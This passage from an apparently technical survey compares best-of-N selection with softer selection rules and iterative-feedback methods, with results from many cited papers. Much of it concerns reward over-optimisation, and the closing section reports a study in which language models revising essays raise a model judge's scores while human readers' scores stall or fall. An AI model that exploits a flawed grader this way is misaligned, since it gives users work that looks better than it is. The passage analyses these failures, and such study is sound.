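*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) is a later, more favourable analysis, co-written by Adam Block, who also co-wrote that paper. It measures success by *win rate*, the probability that the chosen answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. It measures the grader's pairwise error, δ, by how often the grader and the true reward disagree about which of two random answers is better, counting half a mistake when only one of them gives a tie.

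They also replace C. For any number M, let E(M) be the part of the target's probability that lies above M times the base model's probability. In the example where the base model is right 5% of the time, E(10) is 0.5, and E(M) is zero once M reaches 20. They prove that the loss in win rate from using best-of-N is at most a constant times

N·δ·log(1/δ) + E(N/log(1/δ))

As N grows, the first term rises and the second shrinks, so best-of-N can still over-optimise. But at the best N, its guarantee is within a logarithmic factor of the best that any rule could give.

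| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate against the base model |
| Measure of the grader's error | Mean squared error of its scores | Share of pairs that it orders wrongly |
| Measure of the base model's coverage | Average probability ratio, C | Target probability out of reach, E(M) |
| Best-of-N at its best N | Can fall well short of the best rule | Matches the best rule up to a logarithm |
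| Best-of-N at very large N | Can over-optimise | Can over-optimise |

The two results are compatible. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N falls short on problems that depend on rare answers with unusually high rewards. Missing such an answer lowers the average reward a lot but hardly affects the win rate, because a merely good answer also beats most of what the base model writes. The two measures of error also differ. Multiplying every score by ten changes the mean squared error but not the pairwise error or any best-of-N choice. A small error on either measure doesn't guarantee a small error on the other. When both the true reward and the score are either right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent, and the two papers agree that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

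Sriraman and Block call the practical relevance of the earlier result unclear because, in their reading of its experiments, a well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than InferenceTimePessimism, either in accuracy or in the number of answers needed. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual method wherever a developer can tune N. The earlier paper doesn't discuss win rate, but it argues that tuning N is the hard part, because the N at which quality starts to fall may be impossible to know, especially for an individual prompt. It argues that β is easier to tune because a larger N does little harm once β is fixed.

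Win rate suits a product whose users compare two drafts and keep the better one. It measures rare disasters poorly, because a letter that makes the tenant lose the flat counts as one loss, the same as one that is slightly too long. Average true reward is safer when some answers could do serious damage.

Sriraman and Block's bound is also little help in deciding how large N can safely be with an ordinary reward model. If a grader misorders a fifth of pairs, the first term exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, once N reaches 4. The pairwise error is even larger for a grader that gives fine-grained scores on right-or-wrong problems, because it gives different scores to answers that are both right or both wrong. The theorem is best read as a comparison between selection rules.

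### Choosing near the top

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler way to stop a large N from doing harm. The developer draws N answers, keeps the top 1/M of them by score, and returns one of those at random. With N = 1,600 and M = 16, this means a random choice among the best 100. The loss in win rate is at most a constant times

E(M) + M·δ + 1/N

M sets the strength of selection, and a larger N only makes the result more precise. On some problems, this rule provably loses far less win rate than InferenceTimePessimism does even with its best β. If the opponent is not the base model, the guarantee weakens by a factor of up to the largest ratio, over all answers, of the opponent's probability of giving an answer to the base model's. This ratio could be enormous for a much stronger opponent.

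*Soft best-of-N*, a version of which Khattar and colleagues tried on their robot, returns answer i with probability

e^(λ·rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λ·rⱼ)

where rᵢ is the answer's score, and λ now sets the strength of selection.

The rules can be compared directly on the earlier example, in which a grader ranks letters perfectly except that its top 1% are worthless. For the last three rules in the table, the ranks serve as scores and N is very large.

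| Rule | Chance of a worthless letter | Average quality | Average quality without the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Best-of-256 | 92% | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Soft best-of-N, λ = 10 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.02 | 10% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 10% | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Except for best-of-256, these rules make no letter more than about 10 times as likely as it was before selection, so they all return a worthless letter about 10% of the time. The last two do somewhat better than best-of-10 because they exclude low-ranked letters, but they need more draws to find the cut-off. The final column shows that the more cautious rules would have done worse than best-of-256 if the grader had been sound.

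### Tuning the softness

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a way to choose λ, which they call HedgeTune. It needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and looks for the λ at which

covariance(true reward, rank) = 0

among the answers that soft best-of-N would choose. This covariance is also the rate at which average true reward changes with λ. While it is positive, higher-ranked answers are still better on average and a larger λ helps. Once it is negative, a larger λ does harm.

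The first experiment tested soft best-of-N on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, using a deliberately spoiled proxy. The proxy equalled the true reward except among its top-scoring answers, where better answers received lower scores. When the spoiled region was the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from about 50 draws onward.

In a more realistic test with a gold reward model and 44-million-parameter proxies, a well-chosen λ reached the peak of the true reward and avoided the later fall. When a proxy ranked answers the wrong way round at every strength of selection, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

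HedgeTune can also choose N for ordinary best-of-N, or the average N for Best-of-Poisson, a variant that picks N at random each time. Best-of-Poisson closely approximates the best trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence, but it can also over-optimise, so it needs the same tuning.

The method assumes that the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose answers are right if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-N is then right 40% of the time at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 7% at N = 30 and 95% at N = 3,000, so the curve has two turning points. Gui and colleagues prove a narrower result, that the best-of-N curve has no more turning points than the curve of quality against score rank. A developer with labelled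 answers can calculate the whole best-of-N curve instead of looking for a single flat point.

### Preferring typical answers

The rules so far use only the scores of one grader. Regularised best-of-N also uses the other candidates. In the form that Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues describe in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2025), it chooses the answer with the highest value of

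score + β × average similarity to the other candidates

If one of 256 letters gets a very high score for a page of legal threats while the others are polite requests, its low similarity to them counts against it. The rule works best when the grader's worst mistakes are on unusual answers.

A rule that favours answers similar to the other samples, with weight β, works badly when the good answers are unusual. Suppose 5% of the answers to a maths problem are right, 40% share one particular mistake, and two answers have similarity 1 if they reach the same result and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is about 0.05 for a right answer and 0.40 for the common mistake. The right answer must outscore the mistake by more than 0.35β to win, so a large β turns the rule into a majority vote.

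### Asking several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. A cautious developer can use the lowest of the scores, or

average score − λ × variance of the scores

Both versions lower the score of an answer that only some of the models rate highly. They help most when the models make different mistakes. In the earlier example of a grader whose error varies as much as the true reward, the winner at N = 64 was 1.7 standard deviations above average in true quality. Averaging the scores of five such models with unrelated errors raises this to 2.1. With the error correlation of 0.42 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found between leading judges, five models reach only 1.9, and adding more cannot raise the figure above 2.0.

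Subtracting the variance of an ensemble's scores doesn't correct a mistake that all its reward models share. The published evidence is consistent with this. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) found a benefit from ensembles, and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) concluded that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

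Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate how unfamiliar each answer is and subtract a penalty for it. Adam Block is again one of the authors. They call InferenceTimePessimism overly conservative in practice, because it penalises all unusual answers alike, including those that are genuinely better. Their own method has three steps:

1. They take the numbers that the reward model computes at one of its inner layers, T(y), as a description of answer y.
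2. They train a small network, P, to predict T(y) for ordinary answers from the base model. This step needs prompts but no labels.
3. They choose the answer with the highest value of score − λ·‖P(y) − T(y)‖².

The network predicts well for answers like those it was trained on and badly for others, so a large error marks an answer as unfamiliar. The idea reverses a reinforcement learning technique that gives a program extra reward for reaching situations it predicts badly.

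Yu and colleagues used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to write the answers and OASST to score them. They trained the small network only on GSM8K and tested it on GSM8K and two other sets of problems. The table gives accuracy at N = 512.

| Problems | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
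| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented a fall in accuracy and also raised peak accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6%, comparing each method at its own best N. Familiarity therefore carried information about correctness that the score lacked.

The last column weakens the case for the combined rule. Choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward did nearly as well on GSM8K and clearly better on the other two sets. OASST is a small reward model that also did badly in Huang and colleagues' test, and using its scores here mostly made selection worse. These results don't show how much the penalty would add to a good reward model.

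The weight of the penalty in the combined score also matters. In a separate test on GSM8K, raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 increased accuracy at N = 512 from 72.5% to 81.0%. When Yu and colleagues trained the small network to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's inner layer, accuracy at a weight of 0.8 dropped to 74.9%.

Familiarity is only a proxy for reliability. If the base model often writes long letters and the reward model overrates them, the penalty for unfamiliarity won't correct that bias, because long letters are familiar. It may also lower the score of a letter that takes a new and better approach.

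### Adjusting to the shape of the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) propose a rule called *Best-of-Tails* that moves between ordinary best-of-N and something closer to InferenceTimePessimism, depending on how heavy the upper tail of the scores appears. Gui and colleagues explain that it measures the tail with a Hill estimate. In its standard form, for positive values, this is the average of

log(sᵢ / s₀)

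over the highest scores sᵢ, where s₀ is the next score below them. A large value means that the top scores are far apart, which indicates a heavy tail. The rule then uses the estimate to choose how strongly to penalise large changes in an answer's probability.

The method needs no labels, but the overall shape of the scores can mislead. Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy tail does no harm if it comes from correct answers. A measure of the spread of the top scores also did badly when Gui and colleagues used it to predict where a smaller N would help. Given one case where a smaller N helped and one where it didn't, the measure assigned the higher risk to the first only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A measure based on labelled answers did so 98% of the time. Their data lacked the rescaled scores that Best-of-Tails needs, so the result is evidence against relying on the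 spread of scores, but only indirectly against the rule itself.

### Limiting N with labelled answers

Gui and colleagues' method keeps ordinary best-of-N and lowers N only where labelled answers show a problem. They used the PPE pools of 32 answers per prompt and split the prompts into two halves:

1. On one half, they compare the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with the average accuracy of all 32.
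2. If the top four are worse than average, they choose the N between 1 and 32 that gives the highest accuracy. Otherwise they keep N = 32.
3. They measure the result on the other half, and then repeat the process with the halves exchanged.

Across all 65 combinations of task and reward model, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points compared with always using N = 32. Most combinations needed no limit, but in the six where the top four answers were worse than average, the gain was 9.2 points.

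Soft best-of-N, tuned on the same labelled half, gained 0.68 points overall and also 9.2 points in those six. The differences are too small to favour either method, but the limit on N is simpler and uses less compute.

For four of those six reward models, the best N was 1, so most of the gain came from not using the reward model. A developer who has labelled answers should consider dropping the reward model before adjusting λ or β.

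### Stopping early without labels

Yano and colleagues try to detect the danger from the scores of a single problem while the answers are still arriving. Their rule begins after 32 answers:

1. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores so far. It treats the curve with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong ones.
2. If the wrong answers have the larger spread, it estimates n*, the number of draws at which the best wrong answer should catch up with the best right one.
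3. If the number of answers drawn has already reached n*, it stops and returns the highest-scoring answer so far. Otherwise it draws another and repeats the process.

With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and a limit of 8,192 answers, the rule used 28% fewer answers and left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.4% compared with 39.5%. On the problems where over-optimisation occurred, it raised final accuracy only from 4.9% to 8.6%, below the 15.7% reached at N = 32. With another reward model, based on Llama 3.1, it raised final accuracy on these problems from 5.7% to 11.6%, compared with 19.0% at N = 32.

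One likely reason is that accuracy can peak long before n*. Another is that real scores don't follow two neat bell curves.

The rule can also confuse right answers with wrong ones. Yano and colleagues found that wrong answers had the higher average score in about 11% of cases. Usually this only prevents the rule from stopping. But in 1.4% of cases, the right answers had both the lower average and the larger spread, so the rule might stop too soon when more draws would eventually have helped. Requiring the two averages to be at least one point apart before stopping would cut these cases to 0.4%, but it would also reduce the share of cases where stopping can help from 71% to 57%.

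### What selection cannot supply

All of these rules can reduce or prevent a fall in answer quality, but they can only choose from answers the base model has already written. Suppose the landlord would repair the boiler at once if he knew it was still under warranty. If none of the 256 letters mentions the warranty, no rule can return one that does.

If one letter mentions the warranty but the grader gives no credit for that, softer selection will pick that letter only by luck. Some of the missing information might come from a second reward model, but only if it responds to the warranty, or from a familiarity penalty, if letters that mention the warranty happen to look more familiar. Labelled answers can show a developer how far to rely on the score, but they don't change how the grader ranks the letters for the next tenant.

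## Iterative feedback compared with independent samples

None of the 256 letters mentioned the warranty, so no selection rule could have returned one that did. If someone reads a draft and tells the model that the boiler is under warranty, the next letter will probably mention it. In *iterative feedback*, each new attempt depends on earlier attempts and their scores or critiques. Adding these to the prompt changes which answers the model is likely to write, whereas best-of-N draws every answer from the same distribution.

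### Why feedback can need far fewer draws

Suppose an answer has 100 independent yes-or-no parts, and the base model gets each one right half the time. Only about one answer in 6.5 × 10^16 has at least 90 parts right, so best-of-N would need roughly that many draws to find one, even with a perfect grader. If the grader instead scores each part separately and the model redraws the parts one at a time, four draws per part include at least one right draw with probability 1 − (1/2)^4. The finished answer then has about 94 parts right on average, and the model has generated only as much text as four whole answers.

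*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows more generally that when m parts contribute equally to the reward, the number of whole-answer draws needed to raise the average reward by ε grows exponentially with m·ε². If each part is sampled separately, the number of draws per part doesn't depend on m. According to the paper, however, real text is not made of independent parts, real rewards are rarely a simple sum over parts, and scoring every part can take a lot of computation.

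Redrawing part by part also exploits the grader's errors much faster than redrawing whole answers. Suppose the grader has right and wrong reversed on 10 of the 100 parts. The base model gets all ten wrong in only one answer in 1,024. After four draws per part, all ten are wrong in 52% of answers. The score is then about 94, but only about 85 parts are right. The KL divergence from the base model is about 46 nats, compared with at most 0.64 nats for best-of-4 on whole answers. Four draws can therefore mean very weak or very strong optimisation, depending on whether the grader scores whole answers or individual parts.

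*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) warns that step-by-step generation can amplify a verifier's errors, and proposes occasionally erasing and rewriting part of the text to limit this. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports results consistent with this warning. In one setting, search guided by a verifier began more than 20% ahead of repeated sampling, but its lead shrank as the number of samples grew. In another, repeated sampling overtook it at 4 samples and was about 20% ahead at 32.

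Most feedback methods rewrite the whole answer and rely on the model to keep the good parts. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) analyses this for solutions made of a chain of steps, where the success rate of independent attempts can shrink exponentially with the number of steps. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, an independent attempt succeeds about 1% of the time, and the first success takes 87 attempts on average. The average drops to 6 if a critic always identifies the first wrong step and the model keeps everything before it, though both conditions are demanding. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) also proves that methods which build each prompt from earlier answers still need a minimum number of draws in the worst case, though not the same minimum as best-of-N.

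### Iterative Agent Decoding

In the Sketch2Code experiment described earlier, best-of-N was the baseline for a method that Chakraborty and colleagues call Iterative Agent Decoding. It needs only the ability to prompt the model and score its output:

1. The model writes a web page from the sketch, and the verifier scores it.
2. The model receives the sketch again, along with excerpts from the best and worst pages so far and an instruction to improve on the best while avoiding the mistakes of the worst.
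3. The verifier scores the new page. If the page beats the best so far, it takes its place. If it scores below the worst so far, it becomes the new worst.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model has written N pages, and the program returns the best one.

The excerpts contain only the first 200 to 300 tokens of each page, although a page has more than 2,000. Chakraborty and colleagues found that showing whole pages made the new pages less varied.

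The table gives layout similarity, which was also the reward, for pages by Gemini 1.5 Flash. A single page scores 17.9.

| Pages written | Best-of-N | Iterative Agent Decoding | The same with a judge's comments | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.45 | 24.78 | 24.66 | 19.51 |
| 4 | 24.02 | 25.97 | 26.61 | 19.97 |
| 6 | 25.75 | 26.75 | 27.95 | 19.89 |

Iteration beats best-of-N at every N, but its lead shrinks from 3.3 points at N = 2 to 1.0 at N = 6. If a page's score varies by 10 points from run to run, the standard error of each gap is about 0.6 points, so the lead at N = 6 could be chance, though the lead at N = 2 almost certainly isn't. Text and image similarity, which Chakraborty and colleagues recorded only as checks, also rose, to 24.91 and 19.12 at N = 6. As with best-of-N, this is weak evidence against over-optimisation, because layout similarity also depends on where the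 text and images are placed.

Nearly all of the advantage comes from the first revision. The second page adds 6.9 points when the model revises its first attempt and 3.6 when it starts over. The next four pages add only 2.0 points with iteration, compared with 4.3 for best-of-N. Chakraborty and colleagues stopped at six pages, so their results don't show whether best-of-N would have caught up. They also report a smaller gap with a stronger base model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

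The first revision also depends very little on the verifier. When the model writes its second page, the only earlier page is both the best and the worst. Unless the prompt also includes the score, which is unclear from the paper, the verifier affects only which of the two pages is returned. The large gain at N = 2 therefore probably comes from showing the model a draft with an instruction to improve it.

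A judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave the model more specific guidance by comparing each page with the correct one and writing up to 200 tokens of advice, sometimes including code. The advice made no difference at N = 2 and added 1.2 points at N = 6. The paper's text gives a further gain of 2 to 4 points after two pages, but its results table doesn't support this. A deployed system has no correct page to show the judge, so the advice would probably be less useful.

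### The low-temperature test

Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether iteration helped because of the feedback or because it gave the model more chances. They lowered the temperature to 0.1 and below, which removes most of the randomness. Best-of-N stopped improving near 21.9, while Iterative Agent Decoding reached about 26.

Even at temperature zero, iteration can produce new text because each prompt contains different excerpts. The test is therefore good evidence that changing the prompt improves the pages.

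Best-of-N plateaued at low temperature because its pages were nearly identical, not because of the grader. At temperature 0.6, where the pages vary more, best-of-N scores 25.75 with six pages, about as well as iteration did at low temperature. Iteration's higher score at low temperature is therefore not evidence that it avoids over-optimisation.

### Weaker scores and self-criticism

Chakraborty and colleagues tested how much the methods depend on a good verifier by making its scores sparser, and so less informative, and in a separate test by adding noise. When the scores were mildly sparse or noisy, Iterative Agent Decoding still improved on its baseline, but its advantage over best-of-N shrank. When they were extremely sparse or noisy, both methods got worse.

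These comparisons with best-of-N used only two pages per sketch. With two pages, an inaccurate score can make the program return the wrong page, but it can hardly affect the next revision. In a longer chain, the program uses a page with a mistakenly high score as the example to improve on in later rounds. The noise test therefore provides little evidence about how errors build up over many rounds.

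In Self-Refine, a 2023 method by Madaan and colleagues, the same model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, without an outside score. On Sketch2Code, the method gained about two points over a single page and then stopped improving. Even with six pages, it did worse than best-of-2. Some of the model's criticism was too vague to act on, such as a comment that the page's structure and styling "do not reflect the provided wireframe". Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the model struggles to compare a rough sketch with a finished page.

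The comparison puts Self-Refine at a disadvantage, because best-of-N and Iterative Agent Decoding both choose their final page with a score calculated from the correct page. The benchmark's own feedback method had better criticism, from a judge, and used it in a similar way, but it reached only 21.43 after six pages. Chakraborty and colleagues think it did badly because it didn't show the model the best page so far.

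Revision without outside feedback also often fails to improve reasoning and planning, according to *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) and Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026). Sengupta describes a stricter loop for coding agents, which runs checks on each revision, keeps it only if it scores strictly higher, and otherwise returns to the best earlier version.

### Database queries and online shopping

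Chakraborty and colleagues also tested their method on BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns questions into SQL database queries. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query. The model drafts a query, a judge model scores and criticises it, and the model revises it. After several rounds, the system runs all the candidates, groups them by result and picks one from the largest group.

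This did better than best-of-N with the same number of model calls. But the best-of-N baseline also chose its answer by majority, so the test doesn't compare iteration with selection by reward. In addition, the judge could see what each query returned when run, which gave the revisions new information.

The method reached 68.05% accuracy with Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the best earlier system in the comparison reached 65.58% with GPT-4o. When both used GPT-4o, the method led by only 0.4 points, so most of the improvement came from changing the model.

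Webshop is a simulated shop where an agent must find and buy a product that meets a customer's requirements. The success rate counts purchases that meet every requirement, and the progress rate gives partial credit. Best-of-N drew three responses, and iteration used three feedback steps.

| Model and method | Success rate | Progress rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, single attempt | 29.3% | 73.5% |
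| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best-of-N | 30.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, iteration | 38.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o, single attempt | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o, best-of-N | 41.1% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o, iteration | 44.7% | 74.6% |

Best-of-N gained little because the agent kept proposing nearly the same actions, even at temperature 0.6. Some of the gain from iterative feedback may come from its extra instructions, which reminded the agent of the required action format and told it to focus on key attributes.

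With Gemini, the success rate rose by 9 points while the progress rate fell by 2.5. If a success counts as full progress, average progress on the unsuccessful tasks fell from about 63% to 53%. This is better for a customer who wants exactly the right product, but worse for one who would accept something close.

### A proof that assumes a correct reward

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that their method never makes the answer worse. They imagine an ideal model π* that is more likely to write better answers, and define an answer's distance from the ideal as

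d(y) = π*(y*) − π*(y)

where y* is the ideal model's answer and y is the best answer so far. The proof has three steps:

1. The method replaces y with a new answer only if the new one has a higher reward.
2. By assumption, an answer with a higher reward is also one that the ideal model is more likely to write.
3. Each replacement therefore raises π*(y) and lowers d(y). Without a replacement, d(y) stays the same.

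The second step assumes that the reward always ranks answers correctly, which rules out over-optimisation. With an imperfect reward, the proof guarantees only that the score never falls. For example, if the grader scores a letter full of legal threats above a polite and effective one, step 1 replaces the good letter with the bad one, and the method keeps the bad letter unless a later one scores higher.

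The proof also doesn't show that iteration has any advantage over best-of-N, because a program that draws independent answers and keeps the best so far satisfies all three steps. The guarantee comes from keeping the best answer, so methods that return their latest revision don't have it.

### Agents with and without tests

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. The attempts were independent in parallel sampling, while in sequential refinement the agent received a summary of the previous attempt before trying again.

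Without tests, the model chose among its own parallel attempts, while sequential refinement returned its last attempt. With tests, the sequential agent also received the pass or fail result of its previous attempt, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Model | Parallel, no tests | Sequential, no tests | Parallel, with tests | Sequential, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
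| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 73.0% | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 73.0% | 87.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.9% | 61.8% | 74.1% | 77.6% |
| Average | 72.3% | 69.3% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

A single attempt without tests solved 68.2% on average. Refinement based only on the agent's own work raised that average by about one point, but made results worse with GPT-5.4. When tests showed whether an attempt had failed, refinement did better than independent attempts with all three models.

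The tests that gave the feedback also determined the final result, so the experiment shows what iteration can do with a correct reward but could not have detected over-optimisation of the tests. In the parallel results, at least one of five independent attempts succeeded on about 82% of tasks, but the agents selected poorly among them and their choices solved only about 72%.

*Seq@K* (2026) names the measure in the last column, the share of tasks solved within K attempts when each attempt can use earlier ones and their feedback. This measure is the sequential counterpart of pass@k. The attempts aren't independent, so a developer cannot estimate it from the success rate of a single attempt the way they can for pass@k.

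### Why revisions become too similar

Independent samples also won in most of the experiments that Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, ran on competition mathematics and programming. They tested three possible explanations:

- **Selection.** Parallel sampling chooses among all its answers, whereas a chain of revisions usually returns the last one. Giving both methods the same selection rule didn't close the gap. With a perfect selector, the gap remained or even grew.
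- **Long prompts.** Earlier answers make the prompt longer, which might confuse the model. But adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy almost unchanged, at 63.2% compared with 62.2%.
- **Lack of variety.** Models thought less when they could see earlier answers, and often repeated them. On one coding problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program in its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts.

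Gu and colleagues conclude that lack of variety is a main cause. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, they found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs averaged 0.88 when sampled independently and 0.96 when written in a chain. In mathematics, the instruction "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find and correct its mistakes.

Revision stalled here for the same reason that best-of-N stalled in Chakraborty and colleagues' low-temperature test: the outputs were too similar. Whether feedback increases or reduces variety depends on the temperature, the model and how much of the earlier answers the prompt contains.

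Sequential sampling improved with better feedback. At first, Gu and colleagues showed the model only the errors from public example tests, and the chain stopped once a program passed those tests, even if it would fail the hidden tests that decided the result. When they also showed the model errors from the hidden tests, sequential sampling caught up with parallel sampling for two of three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. Gu and colleagues point out that a developer wouldn't normally have feedback from hidden tests.

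### How much the feedback needs to say

*GraphInstruct* (2026) varied the detail of the feedback given to GPT-4o mini as it generated graphs that had to satisfy a list of constraints. With three rounds and no verification, average quality was 0.749. Telling the model only whether it had passed raised this to 0.795. Naming the type of constraint that failed gave 0.802, and a full account of each failure gave 0.810. About three-quarters of the gain came from the pass-or-fail result alone, although the paper concludes that the richness of the feedback matters most.

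Stronger models may need more precise feedback. In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), models edited code that draws diagrams. The weaker model, Qwen, improved even when the verifier's feedback indicated only that the requested change was missing. This feedback made Gemini's results worse, and Gemini did best with an accurate score and early stopping. A strong model's first answer is often right, so feedback that wrongly reports an error is more likely to spoil a correct answer.

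*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a verifier to give useful criticism and compared r rounds of revision with best-of-N at N = r + 1. Revision did better for two of the three answer-writing models. The trained verifier improved both methods in every case, so some of the gain attributed to a feedback loop may come from its better verifier.

### Learning from failures without repairing them

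*Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) describes a system for designing numerical operators, which approximate derivatives in computer simulations of processes such as heat flow. A language model proposed the structure of an operator, a program calculated its coefficients, and a verifier accepted or rejected the result by fixed mathematical criteria.

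| Source of proposals | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Uniform random search | 13.3% |
| Language model without earlier results | 16.7% |
| Language model with the structure of earlier proposals | 26.7% |
| Random search guided by expert knowledge | 50.0% |
| Language model with full measurements of earlier proposals | 55.0% |

The fairest comparison for feedback is between 16.7% and 55.0%, because both figures come from language models. The two conditions used different model schedules, so de Curtò and de Zarzà don't claim that feedback caused the whole difference. The expert-guided search also did nearly as well without any language model.

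When a proposal failed, the system decided at random whether to offer the model a diagnosis and a chance to refine it. The verifier accepted 20 of 42 refined proposals (48%) and 25 of 55 fresh ones (45%). With so few proposals, the true difference could be as large as 20 percentage points in either direction, but the result gives no reason to prefer refining a failed proposal over writing a new one.

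One explanation is that the model could not repair the failures part by part. The program identified the conflicting requirements in 638 proposals, and in 637 of them the problem was in equations that the whole operator had to satisfy. In the example with 100 independent parts, the model can fix one part without disturbing the others. Here, earlier results seem to have helped the model choose better designs from the start.

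The operator that de Curtò and de Zarzà judged strongest came from the condition with a 26.7% acceptance rate, even though another condition had a higher rate. A developer who needs only one excellent answer should therefore compare each method's best results as well as its average.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared the best results that different methods found on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 in model calls per method and problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system that repeatedly selects and modifies earlier programs, on four problems. A simple sequential method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

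The simple sequential method beat independent sampling on four problems, lost on two and tied on three. It never used scores to choose which programs to show, so this modest advantage did not come from score-guided search. Each problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run, so a few of these results could easily change with more runs.

Reformulating a problem could help more than changing the search method. On one problem, where lower is better, all three methods reached 0.3521, slightly better than the earlier record of 0.3523. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, all three reached 0.3482.

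### Counting cost and delay

Two methods with the same N can require very different amounts of computation. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) estimates the computation for each model call as

2 × (number of parameters) × (tokens read + tokens written)

and adds the cost of running the reward model. Suppose the original prompt has 500 tokens and each web page has 2,000. Best-of-6 then processes 15,000 tokens, not counting the scoring. Iteration with two 300-token excerpts processes 18,000. If the prompt contained the whole of the best and worst pages, the total would be 35,000. A judge that reads both the current page and the correct one for each of six comments would add about 25,000.

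For agents, the developer must also decide how long each attempt should be. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared one long run with ten shorter runs that split the same token budget. The ten runs solved more only when each had enough tokens to make progress. On all five benchmarks, newer models generally gained less from parallel runs. The comparison counts a problem as solved if any of the ten runs succeeds, so parallel runs would do worse with an imperfect grader.

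Independent samples have a clearer advantage in speed. Best-of-N can generate all its answers at once, while each revision has to wait for the one before it. Chakraborty and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. If a web page takes 20 seconds to write, best-of-6 takes about 20 seconds plus scoring, and six rounds of iteration take at least two minutes. At that rate, two rounds take 40 seconds and score 24.78 on layout. Best-of-6 scores 25.75 in about half the time, but generates three times as many pages. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiments, the two simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

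## When feedback loops over-optimise too

Feedback makes good answers easier to reach, but also bad answers that score well. Suppose the grader overrates legal threats, and the base model writes a letter full of them once in 10,000 drafts. A best-of-6 sample will include one about 0.06% of the time. In a revision loop, the grader may comment that the letter should spell out the consequences more firmly, and the next draft may be full of threats. The limit on how far best-of-N can raise an answer's probability doesn't apply to such a loop. If the developer doesn't correct the grader along the way (a *frozen reward*), every round pushes towards the same errors.

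### Essays that improved only for their judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this on 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of a language model, the judge, scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Another copy, the author, rewrote it. The cycle ran five times, with GPT-3.5 in both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in the other.

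Both copies and 23 paid readers with a background in the humanities used a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style. Three readers scored each version, and no reader saw two versions from the same chain of revisions, so they could not reward an essay merely for having changed.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the revised essays much higher than the readers did, and in the last round the readers' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar was the only part of the rubric on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the other three parts, the readers' scores stopped rising after one revision or fell towards the end.

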